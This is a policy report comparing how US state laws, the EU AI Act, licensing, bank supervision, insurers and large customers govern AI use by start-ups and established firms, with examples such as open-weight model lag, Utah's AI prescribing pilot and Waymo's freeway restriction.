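In California, every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, which sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add more detailed rules.

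Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company is following its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company could therefore pass more easily by promising less.

None of these thresholds depends on a firm's age. They cover Anthropic, founded in 2021, but not a century-old bank that pays to use Anthropic's models. A start-up that trained a frontier model while earning $50 million a year would have to publish reports on its models but would not need a framework or an audit, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger company's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers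 offer the same models across the country.

### Safeguards in hosted models

Besides publishing reports, a developer that hosts its models on computers it controls can refuse customers' dangerous requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also correct a fault for every customer at once. A new firm gets these protections without employing a safety specialist, much as a new mill could buy a boiler built to a safety code.

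This could cover a large part of the startup economy, because most AI-native startups rely on other companies' models. But some of those models may not be hosted by their developers.

A developer that hosts its model sees requests but knows little about the business behind them. If a lender asks a model to summarize loan applications, the developer cannot easily tell whether an employee will read the summaries carefully or reject everyone the model describes unfavourably. Safeguards in the model work best against uses that are dangerous whoever the customer is, such as making a weapon.

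### Models that anyone can download

A developer loses most of this control when it releases an open-weight model, because customers can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see their requests or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Users can also remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a report by two committee chairmen in the U.S. House of Representatives (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

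The effectiveness of safeguards on hosted models therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of AI capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

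This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. If a developer blocks a dangerous ability in its hosted models, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability within months.

General indexes can be misleading about a particular danger. The House report describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a somewhat longer lag. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best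 existing models could be longer than the lag behind those on sale.

The House report found Chinese open-weight models in use at both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor. Anysphere was founded in 2022, while Airbnb and DoorDash were already established when ChatGPT appeared.

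According to the report, as described in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

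Neither company had paid the Chinese developers or signed a commercial agreement with them. Running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but it also leaves few traces of their use. Regulators can't track that use through invoices, and the developer can't stop it by closing an account. A supplier can also modify an open-weight model, rename it and build it into a product without buyers knowing where the model came from.

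The chairmen who wrote the report are Republicans who want to promote American alternatives, and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. But the examples show that large, established firms also use models outside the reach of a developer's safeguards. Some Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements with large commercial users, which would give the developers some control over big customers but not small ones.

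State laws on developers may not help much with Chinese models. The RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, according to IRMI, so a Chinese model on a server there could fall under it. But collecting a fine from a developer with no American office would be much harder than applying the law on paper. A company that only runs the model is not its developer, so the remaining point of control is the company that uses it.

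### European rules for deployers

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both developers and deployers, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its records for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a new regulation moved most of them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026.

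The Act already bans a few uses of AI and generally requires a company that publishes a deepfake to label it as artificial. Mills also notes that a deployer can take on a developer's duties by selling someone else's system under its own name, modifying it substantially or putting it to a high-risk use. A start-up that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool would bear some of the responsibility along with the company that trained the model.

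Smaller firms get relief but no general exemption. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project, reports that the 2026 changes simplified their obligations. The original Act had already limited their fines. The maximum for most violations of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two. A company with €10 billion in sales could face a fine of €300 million, while a start-up with €2 million in sales could face at most €60,000. The lower cap protects the start-up from ruin but may give it little reason to be careful, even if its system could harm thousands of people.

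Another provision favours established firms. It exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their design changes significantly. Unlike the American steamboat law of 1852, it would let a bank keep an old lending system unchanged while a new competitor had to meet the full requirements. It could also discourage the bank from improving its system, since a major redesign would end the exemption.

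In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the original Act too demanding, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. The delay helps every firm covered by the rules, but an incumbent with a compliance department probably needs it least.

### Colorado's rule for firms of every size

In 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced an AI law that had never taken effect with one that fully covers small firms. The new law drops the earlier version's exemption for small businesses and its protection for companies that followed a recognized framework for managing risk, according to the National Law Review.

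The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The law applies even to a tool that only ranks applicants, if the ranking affects whom an employer interviews.

Suppose a start-up sells such a tool to a Colorado hospital. The start-up is the developer, so it has to describe the tool's intended uses, known limits and training data, and tell the hospital about important updates. The hospital is the deployer, so it has to tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what role the tool played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though the hospital has to offer this only "to the extent commercially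 reasonable".

The company that trained the underlying model may have none of these duties. The law excludes a general chatbot if its terms of use prohibit such decisions and nobody markets it or sets it up for them. This puts the responsibility on whichever firm turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, however small.

The law also limits how much legal risk a hospital can shift to its supplier. If the tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between the hospital and the supplier, and a contract that makes one pay for the other's share is void. The applicant may still not be paid in full. If damages were $1 million and the supplier, a start-up, was 70 percent at fault but had only $200,000, the applicant could be left $500,000 short unless the start-up had insurance or other laws made the hospital pay.

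Colorado's amended AI law has separate arrangements for some established organizations. Insurers that already follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as complying. Healthcare providers covered by federal privacy rules are exempt from most of the law except when they make employment decisions, which is why the hospital in the example is covered. A lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law if it adds what Colorado requires. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers the data AI used to deny them a loan.

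California's automated-decision rules begin on the same day but leave out many small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, process personal information from at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover only systems that replace human decision-making, so a company can avoid them by having a qualified person review the result and make the decision. A ten-person start-up that ranks job applicants for its own hiring would probably be covered in Colorado but not in California.

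Enforcement may be limited despite the law's wide coverage. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general has said that the office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The comments argue on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply.

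It is also unclear what will happen in January. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the earlier law in court. Six weeks later, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

### Supervisors and licences

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have expected banks to keep a list of the models they use, have them tested by people who did not build them, and check the models they buy. This practice began with statistical models for purposes such as lending, but large AI models are harder to test. A bank that rents a hosted model cannot examine its parameters, and the developer may replace it with a new version.

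Supervision of a bank can affect a start-up that sells to it, because the start-up has to answer the bank's questions to win the contract. Bank supervision does not cover a start-up that lends money without becoming a bank. Strict rules for banks could therefore move business to non-bank lenders, as happened in the mortgage market after 2007. Colorado's law reduces the advantage these lenders have over banks because it covers any lender.

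Licensing gives a government more control over entrants, since they cannot operate without its approval. Utah used this power in October 2026, when it let Nolla Health begin a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

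These stages are good at revealing common mistakes. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and the physicians recognized every mistake, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients and a 99 percent chance among the first 500. If it made one with only one patient in 1,000, the chance after 500 patients would be 39 percent. The short list of mild treatments therefore matters as much as the reviews, because it limits the harm from mistakes nobody has found.

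An established clinic could use similar AI with less scrutiny. If a doctor asked a chatbot to suggest an acne treatment and then signed the prescription, the doctor's licence would normally be enough. This is reasonable if the doctor checks the suggestion. But a doctor who approved hundreds a day without reading them would be closer to Nolla's final stage, without having gone through the earlier ones.

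California's treatment of Waymo shows how a government can restrict a licensed company after it has grown. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, is a new taxi operator with a very rich parent company. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

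The new airlines of the 1990s flew too little for anyone to judge their safety from crash records, but Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo's own analysis found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Cars with an average this good can still be dangerous in an unusual situation. California could address that danger by restricting only freeways and keep the apparent benefits on other roads.

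A licence also gives the government a single company to deal with. If thousands of individual drivers had made the same mistake, the state could not have changed their behaviour in a day. But this kind of control covers only activities that need a licence, which excludes most software, marketing and general advice.

### Insurers, auditors and large customers

Even where no regulator is involved, a new firm may need approval from an insurer or a customer. Many businesses carry general liability insurance, and some policies may cover harm caused by AI because nobody thought to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A firm whose insurer adopts them would have to buy separate cover for that harm, and the new insurer could ask how the firm tests its systems.

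Some insurers want to make a business of overseeing AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, much as the Hartford company combined boiler inspection with insurance. But firms with too few assets to pay a court judgment may choose not to buy insurance, since most AI companies, unlike oil producers in Texas, face no general requirement to have it.

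Large customers can be stricter. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois law will change contracts and purchasing checks at companies it does not regulate, because developers' reports and audits will give buyers more to ask for. A hospital could refuse to buy from a start-up that will not name the model it uses or promise to report incidents. The House chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, which would help buyers check whether the product contains a model they do not trust.

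This pressure affects only firms that want to sell to large customers. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot directly to the public does not have to satisfy a hospital's purchasing department. Large customers may also demand paperwork that has little to do with safety, which would favour established suppliers without protecting anyone.

### Whether established firms are safer

Some argue that established firms use AI more safely because they have lawyers, security teams and compliance staff. Surveys support the claim about staff. In a 2025 survey by Pacific AI, which sells tools for AI governance, small companies were less likely than larger ones to have somebody in charge of AI governance, train their staff or monitor their systems. But the survey compared firms by size rather than age, so it provides little evidence about whether a large new firm is more careful than a small old one.

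A firm's compliance staff may not have caught up with AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 63 percent of the 600 breached organizations it studied had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only about a third regularly checked for AI tools that employees were using without permission. Organizations that had not been breached may have done better.

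Both new and established firms that sell AI agents publish little about safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own safety document, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of the established business-software companies or smaller start-ups in the index had published one. A company may test its product without publishing the results, but customers then have to rely on the company's assurances.

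The opposite argument is that established firms are more dangerous because they attach AI to old systems and use it at large scale. DoorDash's six-month estimate shows how hard it can be to remove a model once other software depends on it. The routines that older American factories dropped when they adopted AI might also have helped prevent accidents, though the study of those factories measured only productivity.

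A flaw in an AI system does more harm at a larger scale but is also easier to find. If an AI assistant gave a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 exchanges, a company with 80,000 exchanges a day would give 80 wrong answers daily, while a start-up with 200 would give one every five days. If staff at each checked a random 1 percent of exchanges, the large company would find about four wrong answers every five days, and the start-up would find one about every 500 days. The large company loses this advantage if nobody checks, or if the people who find mistakes cannot get the system changed.

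Nobody has yet tested either argument by comparing AI accident rates in new and established firms. Official data may not settle the question soon. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought against developers and deployers, but the law does not require the report to include the firms' size or age.
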